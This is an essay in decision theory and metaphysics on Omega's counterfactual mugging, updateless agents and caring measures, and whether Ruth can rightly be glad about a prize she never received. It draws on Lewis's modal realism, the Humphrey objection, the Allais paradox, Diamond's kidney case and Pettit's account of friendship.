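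Such an agent still ends up acting mostly for the sake of simple worlds, because she chooses a policy. If she cares about worlds with dragons and worlds without them, "Buy a sword if you have seen dragons, and otherwise don't" is a good policy. Having seen no dragons, she doesn't buy a sword. Suppose she gives simple worlds only 0.1% of her care and all other worlds 99.9%. Suppose she also has full influence over the simple worlds but only 0.025% influence over the others, since an orderly world like ours would be a surprising place from which to influence them. Weighted by how much she cares, her influence is then 0.1% through the simple worlds and about 0.025% through the others, so simple worlds account for about four fifths of it.

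The figures are guesses, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on the guess that an orderly world is a poor place from which to help the others. The proposal also handles the red paint case better than the lottery case. Ruth's policy can be to paint herself only if painting has worked so far, and it hasn't, so she won't. But nothing she has seen distinguishes the worlds where her ticket is about to win from those where it is about to lose, so if she gives a large share of her care to the winning ones, she will still buy the ticket.

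### A prize that depends on a digit of pi

Wei Dai's other version of Omega's offer replaces the coin with the twentieth digit of pi after the decimal point. That digit is 6, which is even, so Omega asks Ruth for $100. An odd digit would have brought her $10,000, but nobody in any possible world receives that money, because the digit is 6 in all of them.

If the weights express how much Ruth cares about each world, she can have the same reason to pay in the digit case as in the coin case. Before anyone looked, she didn't know whether the digit was odd or even, so she sensibly considered both. She could reason that Omega would pay her if it was odd, without working out what else would be true in a world where arithmetic was different. After learning the digit, she can still reason this way and still care about how the offer would have gone if the digit had been odd.

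Ruth can't get the weights from simplicity, however. A short program computes pi, and its twentieth digit is 6 on any computer that runs it correctly. A program that printed an odd digit there would be computing some other number. So the universal distribution gives the odd case no weight, and the one half that Ruth assigned to it must have come from her ignorance.

That makes it hard to say how much past ignorance should count. Suppose Ruth's sister learned twenty digits of pi at school, long before Omega appeared. Both women now know that the digit is 6. If Ruth should pay because she was once unsure, it seems her sister should pay too, because she was also unsure as a child. But as a small child she was also unsure about 7 × 8, and few people would give up money over what Omega would have done if 7 × 8 had been 54. An updateless agent facing a coin flip can go back to a prior she held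 before seeing any evidence, but with arithmetic, going back far enough leads to a mind that can't calculate and so can't choose a policy either.

A more ordinary reason to treat digits like coins is that a policy of paying can earn actual money over many offers, without anyone having to imagine a different arithmetic. The eleventh to twentieth decimal digits of pi are 8979323846, of which five are odd and five even. If Omega had made a separate offer about each one, someone disposed to pay would have gained 5 × $10,000 and lost 5 × $100, for a net gain of $49,500. But when Omega makes only one offer, about one digit, paying just costs Ruth $100, and the policy's success elsewhere doesn't give her the money back.

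A person can learn something about her own reasons by comparing the two versions. If she would pay in the coin version but not in the digit version, it probably matters to her that the other outcome was possible, and perhaps that it exists. If she would pay in both, beliefs about other possible worlds can't be her whole reason.

### Whether it is really care

A critic may say that Ruth doesn't care about the odd digit in any ordinary sense. She follows a rule to multiply $10,000 by one half, and someone has chosen to call the one half "care". On this view, caring about what one doesn't believe is real is only a formal device.

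The way decision theorists define weights lends the criticism some support. The statistician Leonard Savage showed that if a person's preferences among bets are orderly enough, exactly one set of weights represents them as maximising expected utility. Greaves defines a caring measure by the same method, deriving the weights from an agent's choices without asking what the agent feels. Even then, the weights are unique only if we assume that a given outcome is worth the same to the agent in every case. Without that assumption, a weight of 1/2 on a prize worth 10,000 can't be told apart from a weight of 1/4 on a prize worth 20,000, since each contributes 5,000. Choices alone then don't show how likely the agent thinks the prize is and how much the agent values it.

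Suppose that after the coin lands tails, someone offers Ruth a bet that it landed heads. An updateless Ruth declines, because a policy of accepting such bets after tails can only lose money. She also won't order furniture that she could afford only with Omega's $10,000. In every choice whose effects stay in the tails-world, she acts as if she knows how the coin landed. She gives the heads-world weight only when what happens there depends on her policy. So it is more accurate to say that she cares about the heads-world than that she is unsure about the coin.

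The absence of a feeling isn't a strong objection either. Nobody feels exactly four times as much concern for the successor in a branch of weight 0.8 as for the one in a branch of weight 0.2, and nobody feels the utility of $100 as a number. People also have strong wishes about things they don't believe to be real. Someone may badly want it to be true that she would have hidden a refugee if she had lived in an occupied country, although she never lived in one and the refugee never existed. If Price is right that people can care only about what is real, her wish must be a concern about her actual character. That reading is plausible for her wish, but much less so for concern about the creatures on the abandoned grid.

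The criticism is stronger when Ruth wants a reason. Suppose she knows that the digit is 6, has the $100 in her hand and asks why she should give it up. A defender might answer that she cares about the odd case. If "cares" only means that she is disposed to pay, the defender hasn't given her a reason to pay. If it means that the odd case matters to her in some further way, she can examine her own wishes and may find that it doesn't, in which case she has no reason so far to give up the money. If she finds that it does, she can pay without believing anything false about pi or other worlds.

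## Being glad about a prize that was never paid

Suppose the coin landed tails and Ruth paid Omega $100, because a woman with her policy would have received $10,000 after heads. That evening she tells her sister she is glad, and her sister asks what there is to be glad about, since Ruth has lost $100 and received nothing.

### What "glad" requires

Some verbs are factive, which means that what follows them has to be true. Ruth can believe that it is raining when it isn't, but she can't know that it is raining unless it is. Many words for emotions work like "know". *Reasons and factive emotions* (Dietz 2017) gives the example of a man who is delighted that his mother ironed his trousers. He can't be delighted about this unless she did iron them, though he could have hoped that she had. Dietz credits the observation to earlier writers, including the philosopher Robert Gordon. Linguists also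 count "glad" as factive, and Follett's *Clausal complements to attitude predicates cross-linguistically* uses the example "I'm glad you liked the cake".

Dietz also defends the stronger claim that the person must know the fact. Suppose Maria sees Sarah's identical twin fall off a cliff and mistakes her for Sarah. At the same moment, Sarah also falls off a cliff. Maria's belief that Sarah has fallen is true and she has good grounds for it, but it sounds wrong to say she is surprised that Sarah fell. According to Dietz, this is because Maria doesn't know that Sarah fell. A fact that a person is glad about is one of her reasons for being glad, and a fact can be her reason only if she knows it.

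But people can be glad about something that didn't cause their gladness, such as an event they know will happen next week. So the causal isolation of Lewis's worlds doesn't prevent Ruth from being glad about something that happens in one of them.

Ruth may also feel pleasure when she imagines that the coin landed heads and she received the $10,000. Dietz (2023), in *Conditional emotions*, calls such feelings "offline" emotions. Someone who supposes that she will burn at the stake tomorrow simulates the terror she would feel if she learned that this was true. Her heart may beat faster, but she doesn't beg for mercy. Ruth's pleasure is real, but it isn't gladness that she received the money. It also gives her no special reason to be pleased that she paid, since someone who had refused to pay could enjoy the same daydream.

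### Four answers to her sister

Ruth could give her sister any of four answers. Which of them are true depends partly on what possible worlds are.

| Ruth is glad that... | Actualism | Modal realism | Constant-weight view |
|---|---|---|---|
| she received the prize | false | false | false |
| a counterpart of hers received it | false | true | true, but not in the actual world |
| she would have received it after heads | true | true | true |
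| she followed the policy that was better by the prior | true | true | true |

Ruth didn't receive the prize on any view, so she can't be glad that she did.

If Lewis is right, a counterpart of Ruth's did receive the prize. But Ruth can be glad about this only if she knows that modal realism is true. If she merely finds Lewis's arguments promising, she can only hope that a counterpart has the money. The same winners also exist whether or not she pays, so if she had kept her $100, she could have been equally glad that some woman very like her was rich.

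It is true of Ruth that she *would have* received the prize, and an actualist can accept this. But it isn't obviously good news. Her sister might say that Ruth missed $10,000 by one toss of a coin and ought to be disappointed. If Ruth had been disposed to refuse, she would have missed nothing. Ruth still has to explain why this truth should make her glad rather than sorry.

She might answer that she followed the better policy. People say something similar about fire insurance when the house hasn't burned down, but an insured homeowner has had a year without worrying about fire, while Ruth heard of the deal only after the danger and the opportunity had passed. Everyone can agree that she followed the policy with the higher expected value on the prior, but people who update dispute that this made it right to pay. If they are correct, she didn't do the right thing, so she can't be glad that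 she did.

If the prize depended on a digit of pi, no counterpart of Ruth has the money, and it is hard to say what would make it true that she would have received it if the digit had been odd. The safest answer is again that she can be glad she followed a policy that looked better before anyone checked the digit.

Someone's reasons for being glad can also differ from what she is glad about. In an example from Dietz, Margot's brand-new car has been stolen. One of her reasons for being angry is that the car was new, but she isn't angry *that* it was new. Similarly, the size of Omega's prize may be one of Ruth's reasons for being glad, even if what she is glad about is her own policy. So knowing what she is glad about doesn't settle whether she values the merely possible money.

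### How glad she should be

The constant-weight view adds a reason for the counterpart's prize to matter and a measure of how much. Lewis's theory supplies only the winner.

Suppose that λ is 0.1 and that gladness should match the value of what one is glad about. The heads-world then has a weight of 0.05 and Ruth's tails-world has a weight of 0.95. The $10,000 prize counts as 0.05 × $10,000 = $500, so Ruth should be as glad of it as she would be of an actual gain of $500/0.95, or about $526. She has also lost $100, so on balance she should feel as if she had gained about $426. A $1,000 prize would be equivalent to an actual gain of only about $53, which is less than the $100 she paid, so on balance she should be sorry that she paid it.

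The same arithmetic applies to a Ruth whose coin landed heads. She has $10,000, but she should be slightly sorry about the $100 that a counterpart lost after tails, as if she had lost about $5 herself. If she doesn't feel this, either her λ is lower than she thought or her feelings don't match it.

At λ = 1, the two worlds have equal weight, so Ruth should be as glad about the prize in the heads-world as she would be about $10,000 in her own bank account. This is hard to believe, because nobody who had just lost $100 would react like that. An updateless agent can reasonably reply that her weights are for choosing policies and that her feelings needn't match them. But then her choices can't show how glad she ought to be.

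These figures also depend on the assumption that only the coin varies. If every possibility exists, the winners exist whether or not Ruth paid, so they give her no reason to be glad that she did.

### Humphrey's lost election

Ruth's claim that she would have received the prize is true on all three views, but Lewis holds that it is true because of what happens to somebody else. The philosopher Saul Kripke objected to this kind of explanation with the example of Hubert Humphrey's lost election. Humphrey may care very much that he might have won, but Kripke thought Humphrey probably "could not care less" whether a man who resembles him won in another world.

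Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Counterpart Theory and Quantified Modal Logic"*, answered that when Humphrey thinks "I myself might have won", the word "myself" goes with "might have won". Humphrey himself, not the man who resembles him, has the property of possibly winning. He has it because his own character is such that some winners are his counterparts.

Lewis also considered a theory on which Humphrey is a larger thing, made up of himself and his counterparts, and wins by having a part that wins. He saw no advantage in it. Humphrey and Richard Nixon also make up a larger thing, and Nixon won, but that is no comfort to Humphrey. What matters is that the winner is Humphrey's counterpart, and one can say so without the larger thing. In a footnote, Lewis added that anyone who insists that the very same Humphrey wins would do best to treat worlds as stories, which is close to Adams's version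 of actualism. Humphrey would then lose in a true story and win in a false one.

Sider (2006), in *Beyond the Humphrey Objection*, reports that philosophers no longer think Kripke's complaint settles the debate about counterparts. Lewis answers the charge that his theory is about the wrong man, but De, in *On the Humphrey Objection to Modal Realism*, finds two further requirements in the objection. One is that an explanation of what is possible for Humphrey shouldn't bring in irrelevant people. Suppose Tim and Jim have very similar bodies. We can learn that Tim is able to lift a stone by watching Jim lift it, but Tim's ability doesn't consist in Jim's lifting anything. A critic can say that Humphrey's counterparts are likewise, at best, evidence of what is possible for him.

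De's other demand is that an explanation respect people's concerns. If having one property consists in having another, a person should care about having the first if and only if he cares about having the second. De points out that the demand is easier to meet than it looks, because caring about a property that involves someone differs from caring about that person. An amateur pianist can want to play like a certain professional without caring how the professional's life is going. Humphrey can likewise care about being similar enough to a winner without caring about the winner.

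Lewis's reply explains how Humphrey can be right that he might have won, and it makes good sense of some of his concern. If he wants to know whether he was a serious candidate or whether a different speech would have changed the result, then the fact that men very like him win is relevant, because it reflects on him. But the reply doesn't explain why he should want his counterpart's victory, or show that it is any good to him. People still want a glass of water after learning that water is H₂O, whereas Humphrey might well stop longing for the presidency if he became convinced that only another man's inauguration could satisfy that longing.

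On Lewis's theory, Ruth too can be glad that she would have received the prize, because that fact reflects what she and her situation are like. Her grounds for gladness are then much the same as an actualist's. But to be glad about the money itself, she has to care about the woman in another possible world who has it.

Actualists may face a similar objection. If Humphrey doesn't care about a man in another world, he presumably doesn't care about a set of propositions either. De thinks this is a problem only for actualists who reduce possibility to facts about such sets. Adams doesn't, because his account of worlds takes possibility for granted. He can say that Humphrey simply might have won, and that the story in which he wins is a way of describing this.

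Benovsky, in *Alethic modalities, temporal modalities, and representation*, notes that the objection also arises for theories that use counterparts to explain change over time. On such a theory, the woman who will collect Ruth's salary on Friday is strictly a later counterpart of the woman working today. Ruth still cares whether she will get it, so concern for a counterpart isn't unreasonable just because the counterpart is a different individual. But today's Ruth can cause Friday's Ruth to be rich, and Friday's Ruth will remember today's work. Today's Ruth has no such connection to the winner in the heads-world.

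### Regretting a certainty that one gave up

Ruth's sister may agree that Ruth would have received the prize and still doubt that this makes Ruth's evening any better. But people often think that what might have happened affects how good or bad an actual outcome is. The economist Maurice Allais published a famous example in 1953. *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015) discusses a version in which someone draws one of a hundred tickets at random, and a person chooses first between L1 and L2 and then between L3 and L4.

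| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | £0 | £2,500 | £2,400 |
| L2 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| L3 | £0 | £2,500 | £0 |
| L4 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £0 |

On average, L1 pays £2,409 and L2 pays £2,400, while L3 pays £825 and L4 pays £816. The riskier option in each pair therefore pays £9 more on average. Yet people tend to choose L2, which is certain to pay, over L1, and L3 over L4.

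No assignment of utilities to the three amounts of money can justify both choices. Let u(x) be the utility of winning £x. Preferring L2 to L1 requires

100 × u(2,400) > u(0) + 33 × u(2,500) + 66 × u(2,400)

Taking 66 × u(2,400) from both sides leaves

34 × u(2,400) > u(0) + 33 × u(2,500)

Preferring L3 to L4 requires

67 × u(0) + 33 × u(2,500) > 34 × u(2,400) + 66 × u(0)

Taking 66 × u(0) from both sides leaves

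u(0) + 33 × u(2,500) > 34 × u(2,400)

This contradicts the result from the first pair. The two pairs differ only in what tickets 35 to 100 pay, and within each pair those tickets pay the same whichever option the person chooses. Under expected utility theory, those tickets are therefore irrelevant to the choice.

A common defence of these choices appeals to regret. A person who takes L1 and draws ticket 1 wins nothing when she could have had £2,400 for certain. If she takes L3 and wins nothing, she would probably have won nothing with L4 either. Suppose that utility is proportional to money, and that winning nothing after turning down a certain win is as bad as losing a further £r. L1 is then worth £2,409 − £r/100, and she should prefer L2 if r is more than 900. L3 is still worth £9 more than L4.

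This works only if she especially dislikes having turned down a *guaranteed* win. If she only minded missing £2,400, ticket 1 would give her the same regret in both pairs, because L4 would also have paid £2,400 on that ticket. Hiding the ticket's number from her doesn't change this if her regret is proportional to the chance that she would have won. Sixty-seven tickets pay nothing under L3, and one of them would have paid under L4, so her expected regret is 67/100 × 1/67, or 1/100 of the full amount, as with L1.

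### A kidney and a coin

Regret is an actual feeling, so the Allais choices may only show that people dislike feeling bad. An example based on the work of the economist Peter Diamond is harder to explain this way. A hospital has one kidney, and Ann and Bob have equal claims to it and will each die without it. Many people think it is better to toss a coin than simply to give the kidney to Bob. But if u(Ann) and u(Bob) are the utilities of giving it to each patient, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × u(Ann) + 0.5 × u(Bob). This average can't be higher than both utilities, so the toss can't be better than both giving the kidney to Ann and giving it to Bob.

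Bradley and Stefánsson's solution is to assign utilities to combinations of what happens and what would have happened. In the simplest case, a combination is a pair of worlds. One is the actual world, and the other is the world that would have been actual on some supposition, such as that the coin landed tails. The desirability of a proposition X is the average utility of the combinations that make it true, weighted by their probabilities given X:

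Des(X) = the sum, over all combinations ω in X, of u(ω) × p(ω) / Prob(X)

Here p(ω) is the probability of the combination and Prob(X) is the total probability of the combinations in X. This extends the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which propositions are desirable or undesirable and an act is a proposition that the agent can make true.

Suppose that saving either patient is worth 10, and a further 2 if the other patient would have received the kidney had the coin landed differently. If the coin lands heads, Bob gets the kidney and the result is worth 12, because Ann would have received it on tails. If it lands tails, Ann gets it and the result is also worth 12. The toss is therefore worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 12 = 12, while giving Bob the kidney whatever happens is worth 10.

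They call the assumption that rules this out "ethical actualism". It holds that only the actual world matters, so once we know what happens, what would have happened is irrelevant. Despite the similar name, it is independent of metaphysical actualism. A metaphysical actualist can reject it and prefer the coin toss because it is fair, even though she thinks that no second world exists in which Ann has the kidney, and a modal realist who cares only about her own world can accept it.

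Bradley and Stefánsson distinguish ethical actualism from separability, which requires that the value of what happens under one condition not depend on what happens under another. Economists and philosophers had often treated the two as the same. John Broome, for instance, asked how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does. But a person can reject ethical actualism and still accept separability if she cares about what would have happened and values it separately from what did happen.

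That is how an agent on the constant-weight view values things. In the λ formula, Omega's unpaid prize adds a reduced amount of value, whatever happens in the actual world. The formula therefore gives no reason to toss the coin for the kidney. If saving Ann and saving Bob are each worth 10, every result in every world is worth 10, and so is any weighted average of them. The formula doesn't justify the Allais choices either, because before the draw it reduces to ordinary expected utility. In the kidney and Allais cases, what might have happened changes the value of what did happen, rather than adding a smaller payoff of its own.

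Broome preferred to describe the actual outcome more fully. "Bob gets the kidney after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Bob gets the kidney because the surgeon likes him", and the two can have different utilities even if only the actual world matters. Bradley and Stefánsson object that this doesn't explain what makes the first outcome fair. They say it is fair because Ann would have got the kidney if the coin had landed the other way. They admit that they haven't explained why a fact about what would have happened should have moral value.

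The two approaches are compatible. Ann actually had a fair chance. This is a fact about how the hospital treated her, and it consists partly in what would have happened if the coin had landed tails. The hospital owed her a chance and gave her one. We can approve of this without thinking that a merely possible Ann's recovery makes up for the actual Ann's death.

Learning what would have happened can also matter purely because of what it reveals about the actual world. Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes and Ruth has picked one. If someone tells her that she would have found the prize in the other, she should be disappointed even if she cares only about the actual world, because she now knows that her own box is empty. Bradley and Stefánsson use cases like this to show that expected utility theory, as they formulate it, requires implausible beliefs as well as ethical actualism, and they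 conclude that rationality doesn't require maximising expected utility. But Ruth's disappointment doesn't show that she values a merely possible prize. Similarly, she might be glad to learn that Omega would have paid her because it confirmed that she keeps to a policy, though this would tell her little new after she had actually paid.

### Friends who never have to help

Friendship seems to depend on benefits we may never receive. In *Restating the claims*, Pettit defends an account from his book *The Robust Demands of the Good* on which love, honesty and respect all have this structure. Someone who tells Ruth the truth only because it suits him today is not giving her honesty. For that, he must also be disposed to tell her the truth in a range of situations where it would suit him less. Similarly, a friend must be disposed to do her favours in situations that never arise.

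Pettit says he rejoices that someone who loves him would care for him even in extremely improbable circumstances. In one of his examples, from Oscar Wilde's *The Importance of Being Earnest*, a man's beloved cares a great deal about his name. Her love should survive learning that he has a name she dislikes, however unlikely he was to have one. Pettit contrasts this with vaccination, where people want to make an illness less probable. When a danger depends on another person's will, he thinks people want security, which is protection against that person changing her mind, even if she is very unlikely to.

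Under the constant-weight view's λ formula, by contrast, Omega's prize would count for almost nothing if it depended on a one-in-a-million draw. Pettit's concern doesn't shrink in this way, because he values his friend's disposition for what it is, and a disposition that gave way in unlikely situations would be a different one.

Hurley, reviewing *The Robust Demands of the Good*, doubts that even a reliable disposition is enough for friendship. Suppose someone has permanently conditioned a stranger to do Ruth favours in every situation where a friend would, perhaps more reliably than her friends do. Ruth might be pleased to have the stranger around, but she wouldn't have gained a friend. If Hurley is right, two people can provide the same benefits in every situation, actual and merely possible, even though only one of them is a friend. The difference must then lie in something actual, such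 as the trust and affection between Ruth and her friend.

For a metaphysical actualist, it is an actual fact that a friend would have helped, just as it is an actual fact that Omega would have paid. That doesn't settle whether Ruth values the benefit itself, but we can test this by changing the benefit's size. Suppose Ruth has two equally devoted friends. If she had lost her job, which she never did, one could have lent her $10,000 and the other only $100. The larger loan would have been more useful, but few people would say that the richer friend has therefore given her a hundred times as much friendship. Most people value the actual willingness to help and hardly care how large the loan would have been.

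Ruth can apply the same test to her gladness about Omega. With λ at 0.1, a $100,000 prize would have counted as much as an actual gain of about $5,263, ten times as much as the original prize. If her gladness would have grown roughly in proportion, she seems to value the money that nobody in her world received. If she would have been just as glad with any prize large enough to make paying the better policy, she is glad about how she acted, and she can tell her sister so without mentioning any other world.
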